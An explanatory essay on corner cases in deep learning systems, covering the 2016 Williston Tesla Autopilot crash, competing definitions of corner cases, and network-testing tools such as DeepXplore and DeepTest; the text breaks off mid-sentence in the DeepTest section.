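# Corner cases in deep learning systems: how they are defined, how they differ from software bugs, and whether the cure is data

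## Trained networks, software bugs and the engineer's corner case

A corner case in a deep learning system is, roughly, a rare or unforeseen input that a trained neural network handles wrongly or is likely to handle wrongly. Deep learning builds software from examples. A programmer sets up a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, and a computer tunes those numbers until the outputs fit the examples. The term "corner case" is older than its use in deep learning, and engineers define it for networks in conflicting ways. They often compare corner cases to software bugs, but say that a programmer repairs a bug by changing code, whereas a corner case calls for new data and another round of training. Whether that difference is real depends on what goes wrong when a network fails.

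### The crash near Williston

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck's trailer on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, as the truck turned left across the car's lanes. The car went under the trailer at 74 miles per hour, losing its roof, and the driver died. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's name for a set of functions that steer a car within its lane and control its speed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot did not slow the car. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, two separate safety functions, were on but did not respond either.

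The familiar account of the crash comes from a Tesla blog post at the time, quoted by The Next Web (2016), which said the car did not brake because neither the driver nor the software noticed the trailer's white side against "a brightly lit sky". The investigators' findings give that account little support, though they do not rule it out. The weather was clear, the sun was high and behind the car, and a witness driving behind the truck reported no problem with glare. A white surface can still be hard to see against a bright sky without glare, so pictures from the car's camera would help, but none of the images investigators recovered from the car were from the crash.

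The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that it did not identify this one. The board named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. Either driver could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see the other vehicle and react. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and during that time its sensors detected the car driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

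The failure there could have been a mistake in the code, too few training images of trailers from the side, or a product that drivers could switch on where it should not be used, and each would call for a different remedy.

### Rules and weights

A conventional program follows rules that a person wrote. A hotel's booking program, for example, might require the departure date to come after the arrival date. The computer applies this rule exactly, and if the program refuses a booking, a programmer can point to the line of code that caused the refusal.

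Nobody has managed to write rules of that sort for recognising a vehicle in a photograph, so engineers use networks instead. A small image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into kinds, might take as input a grey photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 brightness values. Its output is one number between 0 and 1, which its builders read as the probability that the picture contains a vehicle. The network has 50 units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies every brightness value by its own number, called a weight, and adds up the products. It passes on the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A last unit multiplies the 50 results by 50 more weights, adds up the products, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The network therefore has 51,250 weights. A programmer can write the code for this arithmetic in a few dozen lines, and those lines contain nothing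 about wheels or trailers.

Everything specific to vehicles enters through training. The builders collect pictures, and people label each one "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The weights start at random values. For each picture the computer calculates a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label: a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.01, while a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training tries to make the average of this number small over all N pictures:

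L(w) = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(correct label of picture i, given weights w)

At each step, the computer calculates whether increasing or decreasing each weight slightly would lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. After many thousands of steps, the builders stop training and keep the final weights.

The average loss over the training set governs what happens to rare inputs. Suppose the set has 10,000 vehicle pictures, of which 9,990 show vehicles from behind and ten show them from the side, and the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on every rear view and 0.01 on every side view. The average loss is then about 0.015, and the ten side views account for nearly a third of it, so further training will still push the weights towards handling them. Without those ten pictures, the average loss would be about 0.010, although the network would be just as bad at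 side views, and further training would not adjust the weights to improve on them. Its output on a side view would depend on weights learned from other pictures. That output is often right, since the purpose of training is good performance on new pictures, but nothing in the procedure checks it.

### Bugs, patches and tests

A bug is a mistake in written code that makes a program depart from what it should do. Suppose the programmer of the booking system wrote that February has 28 days. Nobody notices until a guest tries to book a room for February 29, 2028, and the program rejects the date. The guest reports the problem. The programmer reproduces the failure, traces it to the faulty line, and writes a patch (a change to the code) that gives February a 29th day in every year divisible by four.

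Before releasing the patch, a careful programmer runs a regression test, which retries all the inputs the program used to handle correctly. The test shows that the patched program accepts February 29, 2100. The old program correctly rejected that date, because century years are leap years only when they are divisible by 400. An input that the program handles incorrectly only after an update is called a regression. The programmer has to correct the patch, and then permanently adds both this date and the one that prompted the patch to the tests.

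All of this depends on a specification and a test oracle, which programmers tend to take for granted. A specification defines the correct output for each input; here it is the rule of the calendar. A test oracle is any means of checking whether an output is wrong, such as a printed calendar or a second program that testers already trust. If there were no specification, the guest's complaint would be a disagreement about taste, and a programmer with no oracle could run a thousand tests but have no way to tell which outputs were wrong.

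The builders of the image classifier have much less information to work from. A picture of 1,024 pixels in 256 shades of grey can take about 10 to the power of 2,466 forms, and nobody can write down which of them show a vehicle. The labels serve as an oracle only for the pictures that somebody has labelled. Locating a fault is also harder, because thousands of weights contribute to any one output. The code around the network can still contain ordinary bugs, such as a line that turns every photograph upside down before the network receives it, and a programmer can patch those as usual.

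### Edge cases and corner cases before deep learning

Engineers used the terms "edge case" and "corner case" long before they applied them to neural networks. An edge case occurs when one operating parameter is at its limit, while a corner case requires several unusual conditions together. If a loudspeaker distorts whenever somebody turns it to full volume, that is an edge case. If it distorts only at full volume, with the bass at maximum, in a humid room, that is a corner case, and its maker could test volume, bass and humidity one at a time and never find the fault. The terms come from geometry. If each parameter has a minimum and a maximum, the permitted settings form a box, and with n parameters the box has 2ⁿ corners. Three parameters give eight corners, which a tester can check in a morning, but twenty give more than a million.

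In automated driving, the meanings of "corner case" and "edge case" have drifted from "extreme" towards "rare". BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), a vocabulary from the British standards body, defines a corner case as a "rare but plausible combination of two or more independent parameter values" and an edge case as a single rare but plausible value. Its entry for edge case, however, describes a corner case as a combination of values that are rare in themselves. That description excludes ordinary values that seldom occur together, which the first definition includes.

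Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, has used the term in both senses. Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) reproduces a passage from one of his papers in which corner cases are "combinations of normal operational parameters", some of which are not edge cases at all. A footnote to his later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes a corner case as two or more values that each run into an edge case at once. The essay also gives a good example of a combination of normal parameters, although Koopman calls it an edge case. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person, a pole and a sign. A car should stop at the fixed sign and go on once the way is clear, but in front of the worker it should stay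 where it is until the worker turns the sign round.

The older usage also depended on a known list of parameters. The maker of a loudspeaker knows which knobs it has and how far each one turns. Nobody has such a list for a public road, so nobody can count its corner cases.

### Where the training data lie

For a network, the training data take the place of the list. The training distribution is how often each kind of input and label occurs in the training data. The input space is the range of all inputs the network could receive, and a thin region is a part of it with few or no training examples. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training data.

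Koopman explains these ideas with a simplified picture of two clusters of driving data, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and a system might treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet without good grounds for either. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, so the system has no basis for a response. He adds a harder case, a dry road made slippery by spilled oil. Such roads belong to the everyday driving that the data should represent, but they are so rare that a dataset can easily contain none.

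An input can also be common on the road but rare in the training data. Trucks turn across highways every day, and the NTSB puts intersection crashes at 36 percent of all crashes. That doesn't show whether the car at Williston had any training data for such a scene, and a second official investigation is more informative on that question.

### What was missing at Williston

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, examined whether the Tesla had a defect. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) explains that the car's camera system ran on a chip from the supplier Mobileye and classified objects using a large dataset of vehicles photographed from the rear. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a "true" target in that dataset. Taken alone, this looks like a typical gap in the data with a simple fix, which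 is to add side views and retrain.

That remedy would probably not have stopped the car. Automatic braking required the camera and the radar to agree, and the radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the radar "tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign" to avoid braking for no reason (reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Tesla Autopilot death*). An industry research project that NHTSA cites had met the same difficulty by 2011. Its test systems could not respond reliably to crossing vehicles, and its final report warned that braking for them had to be weighed against more false alarms.

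The limitation was also widespread. None of the dozen carmakers NHTSA asked had designed its emergency braking, through the 2016 model year, to act on crossing vehicles. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing its path. Since the failure could be reproduced in two makes of car, the colour of the trailer and the brightness of the sky may have had little to do with it. A later accident weakly supports this. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Tesla Model 3 that struck a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, before sunrise, so a bright sky could not have hidden the truck.

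Whether the crash counts as a bug depends on the standard used. The car did what Tesla designed it to do, but not what a driver might expect of something called Autopilot. NHTSA identified no defect and no incident in which the systems failed to perform as designed, though it added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed. The NTSB criticized the conditions in which the system could be used. Tesla's manual reserved the steering function for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let the driver switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where he died, which had side roads and driveways. The board recommended that manufacturers confine such systems to their operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A programmer could do much of that with an ordinary rule that checks the type of road on a map.

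Tesla's own changes combined code and data. Its September 2016 update shortened the time a driver could keep hands off the wheel before a warning and disabled automatic steering after three warnings. It also prepared the cars to rely more on radar. Fortune (2016) reported that the cars would first gather data for a "whitelist" of road signs, bridges and other harmless objects that can resemble threats on radar, and would brake on radar evidence only once the data showed that false braking would be rare. The whitelist was a data-based fix, but it was a list of known objects and involved no new labels for the camera's network.

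Mobileye said in a statement published by Electrek that emergency braking of that generation was meant to avoid rear-end collisions, and that from 2018 its systems would detect vehicles turning across a car's path. That suggests why the dataset contained rear views, since a product for avoiding rear-end collisions needs images of vehicles from behind. At Williston, the gap in the data and the limit in the specification very likely came from the same decision, so an engineer cannot tell from the crash alone which to fix first.

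## How corner cases are defined for neural networks

Researchers have proposed at least five ways to define a corner case for a neural network, and an input can be a corner case under one definition but not another. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) noted in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* that no definition was universally accepted. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) found in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that the meaning still varied from paper to paper. Most of this work concerns cars, though several of the definitions would apply to any network. The choice of definition matters for the comparison with software bugs, because some definitions imply, without any experiment, that new data is the cure.

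### Wrong behaviour

The simplest approach looks only at the output. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods written largely by engineers at carmakers, suppliers and German research institutes, count as corner cases all inputs that lead to "unexpected or incorrect behaviour". If f(x) is the network's output for an input x, and y(x) is the correct output, the incorrect part of this is

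f(x) ≠ y(x)

Houben and colleagues chose this definition over the older engineering one, in which a corner case is a rare combination of input values, and they don't require corner cases to be rare. The word "unexpected" is less precise, because they don't say whose expectations count. Applying the definition also requires a test oracle to supply y(x).

This definition does not depend on what caused the error. *Criteria for Uncertainty-based Corner Cases Detection in Instance Segmentation* (2024) starts from the same definition and lists causes that range from unusual data to the network's architecture and training settings. It then treats the inputs on which a network is most uncertain as corner cases. This is a different test, because a network can be wrong without being uncertain. Houben and colleagues report that image classifiers often give confident answers on out-of-distribution inputs.

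Ouyang, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner case data description and detection*, widen the set by allowing a perturbation, a small change δ to the input:

C = {x : DL(x + δ) ≠ label(x), with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε}

Here DL is the trained network, label(x) is the correct class of the unchanged input, and ε is the largest change allowed. An input belongs to C if the network misclassifies it after at least one change of size ε or less. For example, a toy network might sort numbers into "low" (below 5) and "high" (5 and above), with ε set to 0.3. The network correctly classifies 4.8 as "low", but 4.8 is a corner case because adding 0.3 gives 5.1, which the network classifies as "high". 4.6 is not a corner case, because the allowed changes can raise it only to 4.9. If the correct label for 5.6 is "low", then 5.6 is also a corner case, since the network misclassifies it with or without a change.

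The set therefore contains plain errors and correct answers that lie close to the decision boundary, the line at which the network's answer changes. A person has to choose ε, which determines how many correct answers the set includes. If the toy inputs ran from 0 to 10, an ε of 6 would make them all corner cases. The formula also works only if a change of size ε never alters the true class, and this fails once ε is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8. In their experiments, Ouyang and colleagues counted only misclassified inputs, so their working definition was close to Houben and colleagues'.

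### Relevance

Many wrong outputs make no difference to a car. For Bolte and colleagues, a corner case exists when there is a relevant object, in a relevant location, that a modern automated driving system cannot predict. All the conditions must hold together:

corner case = relevant object AND relevant location AND NOT predictable

Bolte and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that suddenly enters the top of the camera picture. The system may fail to predict it, but it seldom matters for driving. A pedestrian is a relevant object, but one who behaves erratically far away may not matter either. They also leave out dangerous events that the system can predict, reasoning that it will then respond suitably. This is optimistic, because a car can predict a collision correctly and still brake too late.

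*What Does Really Count* (2023), a paper on weighting corner cases by relevance, credits Bolte and colleagues with first defining them for automated driving. Researchers have since applied relevance to data other than camera images. In *Space, Time, and Interaction*, Rösch, Heidecker and colleagues built a taxonomy of corner cases in trajectory data, the recorded paths of road users. In this taxonomy, a swerve right beside the car matters more than the same swerve far away.

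Bolte and colleagues turned their definition into a score for each frame of a video. One network predicts the next frame from the frames before it. A second network performs semantic segmentation, which means that it assigns every pixel to a class, here one of 19 such as road, sky or person. A program subtracts the predicted frame from the real one and keeps the error only at pixels that the second network has assigned to one of eight movable classes, among them persons, cars and bicycles. It then weights the squared errors by height in the picture, because objects lower down tend to be nearer:

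s(t) = Σ eᵢ² · (1 − hᵢ / (H − 1))

The sum runs over the pixels i in the eight classes. Here eᵢ is the prediction error at pixel i, hᵢ is the pixel's row, counted from 0 at the bottom, and H is the number of rows. The bottom row therefore has weight 1 and the top row weight 0. Finally, the program rescales the scores so that the lowest in the recording is 0 and the highest is 1.

In a demonstration video from Stuttgart, the highest-scoring frame showed a woman crossing the road in a curve, which is a sensible result. But because of the rescaling, at least one frame will score 1 even if the drive is uneventful, so the score ranks the frames of one recording without testing whether they meet the definition. A pedestrian also adds nothing to the score if the segmentation network mistakes them for part of the road, because the program sets the error at those pixels to zero.

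Houben and colleagues nevertheless summarise the same paper as being about situations in which a detector misses relevant objects at relevant locations. That is a different condition, because a detector can miss a pedestrian who stands still in plain view even though she is easy to predict.

### Levels from pixel to scenario

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopted the relevance definition and arranged examples under it. Their scheme, which they introduced in a 2020 paper, has five levels, ordered by how hard the cases should in theory be to detect.

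| Level | Kinds of corner case | Examples from Breitenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | A few pixels out of range, or many | Dead pixels; overexposure at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | A lasting change in how the world looks | Heavy snow; driving on the left after the Channel Tunnel |
| Object | An unfamiliar thing | A bear in a residential street; a person with a rollator |
| Scene | Known things in unusual numbers or places | A demonstration; a rush-hour traffic jam; a fallen tree |
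| Scenario | A sequence that is risky but known, new but harmless, or new and dangerous | Overtaking a cyclist; a first railway crossing with open gates; a person stepping out from behind a trailer |

The scheme sorts corner cases into five levels (pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario) but gives no formula for any of them. An input counts as a corner case if someone judges that it resembles the examples for at least one level.

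Several of the examples do not fit the definition above them. A dead pixel is not an object in a relevant location, and Breitenstein and colleagues themselves describe the open railway crossing as harmless. They write that all corner cases depart from normal traffic, yet they include overtaking a cyclist, which is very common and which they class as already known from training. The scheme works better for its practical purpose. They wanted the examples to serve almost as "stage directions" for people recording data, who can use examples such as a fallen tree or a person on crutches to plan what to film.

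*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker, Breitenstein et al., 2021) extended the scheme to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It grouped the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers, and added a method layer for corner cases that come from the network itself or from the distribution of its data. According to *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein et al., 2021), experts can describe corner cases on the first three layers, while those on the method layer appear when a network reaches its limits, for instance because its training data was incomplete.

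The method layer changes the taxonomy more than its place at the end of the list suggests, because identifying a method-layer case requires running a particular network on the data, whereas anyone can recognise a fallen tree in a photograph. In effect, the taxonomy includes the wrong-behaviour definition as one of its categories. Bogdoll and colleagues themselves describe corner cases more loosely, as data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation and that appear rarely or not at all in datasets. They also point out that a description of the operational design domain is little help in finding such cases, because many of them are, by definition, things its writers left out.

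The levels are still in use. *ExceptionDrive* (2026), a benchmark for path planning in driving systems, describes corner cases as ranging from changes in the sensor image and unusual objects to rare scenes and dangerous interactions.

### Weighted loss

Earlier definitions fall into four groups, based on wrong behaviour, relevance, novelty, and information gain (how much an example would help train a network). Under the information-gain view, a useful example can be a corner case even if it is common. The groups overlap. The set that Ouyang and colleagues define belongs under wrong behaviour but also fits information gain, because examples near a decision boundary tend to be informative. Bolte and colleagues' definition can go under wrong behaviour or relevance.

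A definition from 2024 tries to bring the groups together, and it exists in a verbal and a mathematical version. In words, a corner case is an input that is relevant to the task, for which the network's prediction is highly uncertain, and of which more examples in training would be expected to improve the network overall. Once any of this stops being true, the input becomes an ordinary one. In symbols, a relevant input x is a corner case if

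min over ŷ of ∫ w(x, y, c) · l(y, ŷ) · p(y | x) dy > τ

Here ŷ is the prediction and y is a possible correct output. The loss l measures how far apart they are, and p(y | x) is how likely each y is for the input x. The weight w expresses relevance in a context c, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and an engineer sets the threshold τ. For a classifier, the integral becomes a sum over the classes. The minimum is the loss that remains after the best prediction possible with full knowledge of p(y | x).

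Suppose a camera at dusk produces a blurred upright shape, and half of all shapes that look exactly like it are pedestrians and half are posts. The best prediction is a probability of 0.5 for each. With the logarithmic loss used earlier for the image classifier, this gives ln 2, or about 0.69, whichever answer is right. The weighted loss is 6.9 if the shape is close to the car and has a weight of 10, but 0.69 if it is far away and has a weight of 1. With τ set at 2, only the nearby shape is a corner case, which is the desired result.

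But more data will not lower that 0.69, because the picture does not contain the answer. A network trained on a million dusk scenes would still have to predict 0.5. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic. Training data can reduce only the epistemic kind. The minimum in the formula removes the epistemic kind and leaves only the aleatoric, because more data could not improve the best possible predictor.

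The formula fails in the opposite way on the side view of a vehicle. The image classifier had a loss of about 4.6 on this picture, and more side views in training would very likely have helped. But any person can see that the picture shows a vehicle, so p(vehicle | x) is 1 and the best possible prediction has a loss of zero. Multiplying that loss by any weight still gives zero, which cannot exceed the threshold. The formula therefore accepts an input that data cannot help with and rejects one that it probably can, while the verbal version does the reverse.

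An engineer can avoid this by using a trained model's estimate of p(y | x) instead of the true probabilities. A toy example published with the formula appears to use a classifier's predicted probabilities for two classes in this way, and the expected loss is high both along the boundary between the classes and in areas far from their centres. Such an estimate mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and more data can reduce it. However, confident errors get a low expected loss. If a network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.01 and "no vehicle" 0.99, the expected loss calculated from those probabilities is only about 0.06, even when a vehicle is present. Calibration adjusts a network's probabilities so that, for example, answers with 90 percent confidence are right nine times in ten, but it helps only as long as new inputs resemble those the engineers calibrated on.

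The excess loss, which is the loss of the actual network minus the loss of the best possible predictor, would match the wording more closely. It is 4.6 for the side view, and zero for the shape at dusk if the network predicts 0.5 there. Calculating it requires correct labels, which a car on the road does not have. A large excess loss shows only that a better prediction was possible. More data might not produce that prediction, because the network may be too small, or its input images too coarse, to learn the distinction.

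Schmidt and colleagues criticize the weighted loss for different reasons. They argue that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that dependence on a specific model makes corner cases harder to identify. Their alternative uses no weights.

### Low probability under the training data

*A-Eye* (2022) was an early example of defining corner cases by what the training data lack. Engineers use the term for a situation outside the normal operating parameters, which the paper interpreted for machine learning as a situation or object that was not part of the training data. But it collected corner cases by a different criterion. Two people could control the vehicle, and the paper recorded a corner case when one of them intervened, taking this as evidence that the segmentation network had understood the situation poorly. *Corner Cases in Data-Driven Automated Driving* (Zhou and Beyerer, 2023) also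 tied corner cases to data. It sorted them by cause and considered a network's performance in relation to the data points available during development.

Schmidt and colleagues, who worked at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, made the idea exact. Let P be the distribution of inputs and labels in the training data. A new sensor reading x with label y is a corner case if and only if

P(x, y) ≈ 0

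They then distinguish two main kinds. In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar thing appears in an otherwise familiar picture. The label is new, and so is the part of the picture that shows the thing, but the picture as a whole is not:

P(y) ≈ 0, P(part of x) ≈ 0, P(whole of x) > 0

A covariate corner case is a change to the entire picture, such as fog, while everything in it belongs to known classes:

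P(x) ≈ 0, P(y) > 0

Their example uses Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities. The dataset contains no bad weather or aeroplanes, so for a network trained on it, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case and a foggy street would be a covariate one.

A corner case can satisfy the general definition without satisfying either of the special ones. A life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus looks like something the training data contain, and "bus" is a common label, so P(x) and P(y) can both be well above zero. But the data lack the pairing of that appearance with that label, so P(x, y) is close to zero, as the general definition requires.

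A bigger difficulty is the sign ≈. Schmidt and colleagues use the empirical distribution, which, taken literally, gives each of N training examples a probability of 1/N and everything else zero. Every new photograph would then be a corner case, even one taken by the same camera a moment after a training picture. The definition therefore needs a rule for how close is close enough. Their detector summarises each picture by the average activity inside a trained network, then either measures the distance to the 50th-nearest training picture or fits a smooth distribution to all of them. Both methods are reasonable, but the definition requires neither, and both depend on the kind of trained network whose weaknesses are in question. If that network responds to two kinds of picture in the same way, the distance between them will be small.

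The older levels only partly map onto these categories. Pixel and domain cases become covariate, object cases become semantic, and scene cases can be either. Most risky scenarios fit neither category. For example, a driver slows down beside parked cars because a child might step out, but the image may show nothing unusual. Schmidt and colleagues call such scenarios observability corner cases and leave them to future work.

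### Four inputs compared

The differences show most clearly when every definition has to classify the same inputs. The table uses the mathematical version of the weighted-loss definition.

| Input | Wrong behaviour | Relevance | Levels | Weighted loss | Low training probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handwritten digit, read correctly, that flips under a tiny change | Houben and colleagues: no. Ouyang and colleagues: yes | No | No | No | No |
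| A foggy street, read correctly, with no fog in training | No | No | Yes, domain level | Only if the fog hides something that matters | Yes, covariate |
| An ordinary pedestrian nearby whom the network misses | Yes | Disputed | Only on the method layer | No | No |
| A traffic jam, read correctly | No | No | Yes, scene level | No | Depends on the training data |

The digit is a corner case only because of its neighbours. It resembles thousands of training examples, people agree on what it is, and the network reads it correctly. Putting it on a speed-limit sign would not change whether it counts as relevant, because the eight movable classes that Bolte and colleagues score do not include traffic signs. The altered digit, by contrast, is an outright error, and Heidecker and colleagues discuss such deliberately altered inputs under their method layer.

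The foggy street causes no error, so it is a corner case only if corner cases are defined by data rather than by failure. The evidence for including it depends on how thick the fog is. Schmidt and colleagues found that light fog was hard to tell from clear weather and barely reduced their networks' accuracy, and they concluded that its probability under the training data was not really close to zero. Thicker fog was easier to detect and reduced accuracy more.

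Most of the definitions exclude the missed pedestrian, the case a safety engineer would least want to leave out. She looks like the pedestrians in the training data, so her probability under that data is not low. Any person could identify her, so the best possible prediction has no loss. She is neither unfamiliar nor in an unusual place. Under the relevance definition, whether she counts depends on what "predict" means. If she is walking steadily along the kerb, her path is easy to predict, so she does not qualify unless one accepts the reading by Houben and colleagues, in which missing her is enough. One could also argue that a system cannot predict a person it has not detected, but the score that Bolte and colleagues built would not register her on those grounds.

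Breitenstein and colleagues list the rush-hour jam as a collective anomaly, a known object in unusual numbers. Schmidt and colleagues object that the Level 3 cars sold by BMW and Daimler, which drive themselves under set conditions with a driver ready to take over, work only in traffic jams. (They cite Bogdoll and colleagues for the example, but it comes from the table by Breitenstein and colleagues.) The objection is a good one, because whether a jam is unusual depends on the car. A network built for jams has presumably trained on many of them, but the training data for a network trained only on open roads might contain none, and for that network the same jam could have a probability near zero.

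### What follows for the cure

Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, an example is no longer a corner case once engineers add it to the training data. Different kinds of weather, for instance, would no longer be corner cases once a network had been trained on them. Schmidt and colleagues present this as a strength of the definition and conclude that engineers can resolve corner cases by adding samples. They suggest finding samples through active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples that people should label next, or creating them by altering existing pictures to imitate expected disturbances.

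This is true as a statement about probability, and no experiment could contradict it. Suppose engineers add a thousand foggy pictures and retrain, and the network still misreads foggy streets. Under the definition, those streets are no longer corner cases, even though the errors remain. Likewise, if the camera's dataset had included side views, the trailer at Williston would not have been a corner case, but the crash would probably still have happened.

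The verbal version of the weighted-loss definition also makes data the cure by definition. An input counts as a corner case only if more inputs like it would be expected to help, which excludes any error that no data could correct. Under the formula for the same definition, new data can never stop an input from being a corner case, because the best possible predictor stays the same whatever the engineers collect. Under the definition by levels, data can remove some corner cases but not others. Joining a freeway, which Breitenstein and colleagues give as an example of a novel scenario, stops being novel once the training data contain it, but a dead pixel remains a pixel-level corner case even for a network that handles dead pixels well.

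Only the wrong-behaviour definition leaves open whether data is the cure. If a corner case is an input that the network gets wrong, somebody has to add data, retrain and check the output to learn whether the error has gone. The definition does not mention the training data, so it also leaves open whether errors occur where training data is sparse. The claim that corner cases are a data problem is a claim about how errors relate to rarity, and an experiment can test it only by measuring the two separately.

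## The view that corner cases are the bugs of learned software

Software engineers who test neural networks tend to start from a program's incorrect behaviour, regardless of what caused it. If a program steers a car into a guard rail, it makes no difference to the passenger whether a person wrote its rules or a computer derived them from examples. When Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) presented DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer cars, they called the wrong outputs of networks in corner cases "analogous to logic bugs in traditional software". A logic bug makes a program produce the wrong result without stopping it from running, like the booking system's 28-day February.

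This version of the analogy also covers repairs. Just as a programmer who detects a bug patches the code, an engineer who detects an erroneous output can add the input that caused it to the training data. The engineer may also change the network's structure or parameters, so data is not the only cure in this version.

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defined a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. The definition does not mention code, so a network's wrong output is a bug as long as somebody has specified the right one.

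### The case for testing networks like programs

Engineers usually measure a network's accuracy on a random part of the dataset that they kept out of training. Inputs that are rare in the dataset are about as rare in this test set. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, compared this with testing a program on a few random inputs. Their example is a program that accepts any 32-bit number and fails on only one, so a random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the failure. Similarly, a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars might mistake a face for a car only if the nose is red, and a random test set is unlikely to include such a face.

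Programmers have tools that examine a program's structure and search for inputs that make it fail, and people who hold the bug view want the same for networks. Kohli and colleagues tested agents, programs that learn by acting in an environment, on finding a goal in a three-dimensional maze. The agents matched humans on average, but a search for the worst mazes turned up surprisingly simple ones in which they failed to reach the goal. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, so a good average is no evidence that these failures are absent. The group's search methods could detect in minutes failures that would have taken days to find at random, or that testers might have missed.

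The crash near Williston is a weaker example, though both DeepXplore and DeepTest, which have two authors in common, cite it. DeepXplore says that such a case never appeared during testing because it was not in Tesla's test set. But engineers already knew that emergency braking of that generation was not designed for crossing vehicles, so a test would only have confirmed it.

### Networks that check one another

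To search for failures automatically, a tester needs an oracle that works without a person labelling every picture. DeepXplore gets one by applying differential testing to neural networks. In this older technique, a tester runs several programs with the same purpose on the same input. For example, if two C compilers translate a program differently, at least one of them is probably wrong.

The tool starts with a seed, an ordinary unlabelled input that all the networks assign to the same class, c. It picks one network, j, at random and alters the input to lower that network's probability for c while keeping the others' probabilities high. The quantity it tries to increase is

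obj₁(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c]

The sum runs over all the networks except j. Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, and λ₁ sets how much weight the tool puts on changing network j's answer. Suppose there are three networks, j is the third, and λ₁ is 1. If each network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a red car, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If an altered picture lowers the first two probabilities to 0.8 and the third to 0.2, the objective rises to 1.4, and the third network now gives a different answer from the others.

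A second term rewards the input for activating a part of the network that earlier tests have not reached:

obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here fₙ(x) is the output of a unit n that has stayed below a chosen threshold on all tests so far, and λ₂ balances the two aims.

DeepXplore increases this joint objective by gradient ascent. The method resembles training, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, but DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the objective and moves the pixels in the direction that increases it. It repeats this until the networks disagree.

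Without limits, the procedure could produce pictures that no camera would take, so the tool restricts each step. The lighting constraint makes it brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount. Another lets it add only small black rectangles, which imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the tool may add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that the app keeps working.

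Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, general photographs, road scenes, PDF files and Android apps. Starting from 2,000 seeds, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 inputs per network on which networks disagreed, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One steering network correctly turned left in a road scene, but turned right, into the guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker.

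When classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. To label the inputs for retraining, Pei and colleagues took a majority vote, assuming that most of the networks would be right. The method also needs networks that differ enough. When they compared two small digit-recognition networks whose training sets differed by one picture out of 60,000, the tool found no disagreement in 1,000 steps.

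More seriously, differential testing cannot detect an error that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered such errors unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Yet their own three driving networks had closely related designs and the same training set, so all three lacked any kind of scene missing from that set. Cars from different makers can also share a weakness. The Tesla and the Mercedes that NHTSA describes both failed to respond effectively to a crossing vehicle, so a differential test of the two would not have flagged the error.

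### Rain that should not turn the wheel

DeepTest can find errors with only one network. It relies on a metamorphic relation, a rule about how a known change to a program's input should affect its output. For example, a tester who does not know the sum of two long numbers can still check that a program gives the same answer when the numbers are added in either order. Similarly, adding rain to a photograph of a road should leave the correct steering angle roughly the same.

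Tian and colleagues took photographs that came with a human driver's steering angle and altered them in nine ways. Some changes were simple, such as a shift in brightness or a small rotation, while others used Photoshop filters to imitate rain or fog. As a car can safely steer at slightly different angles, they allowed a margin. An output passes if

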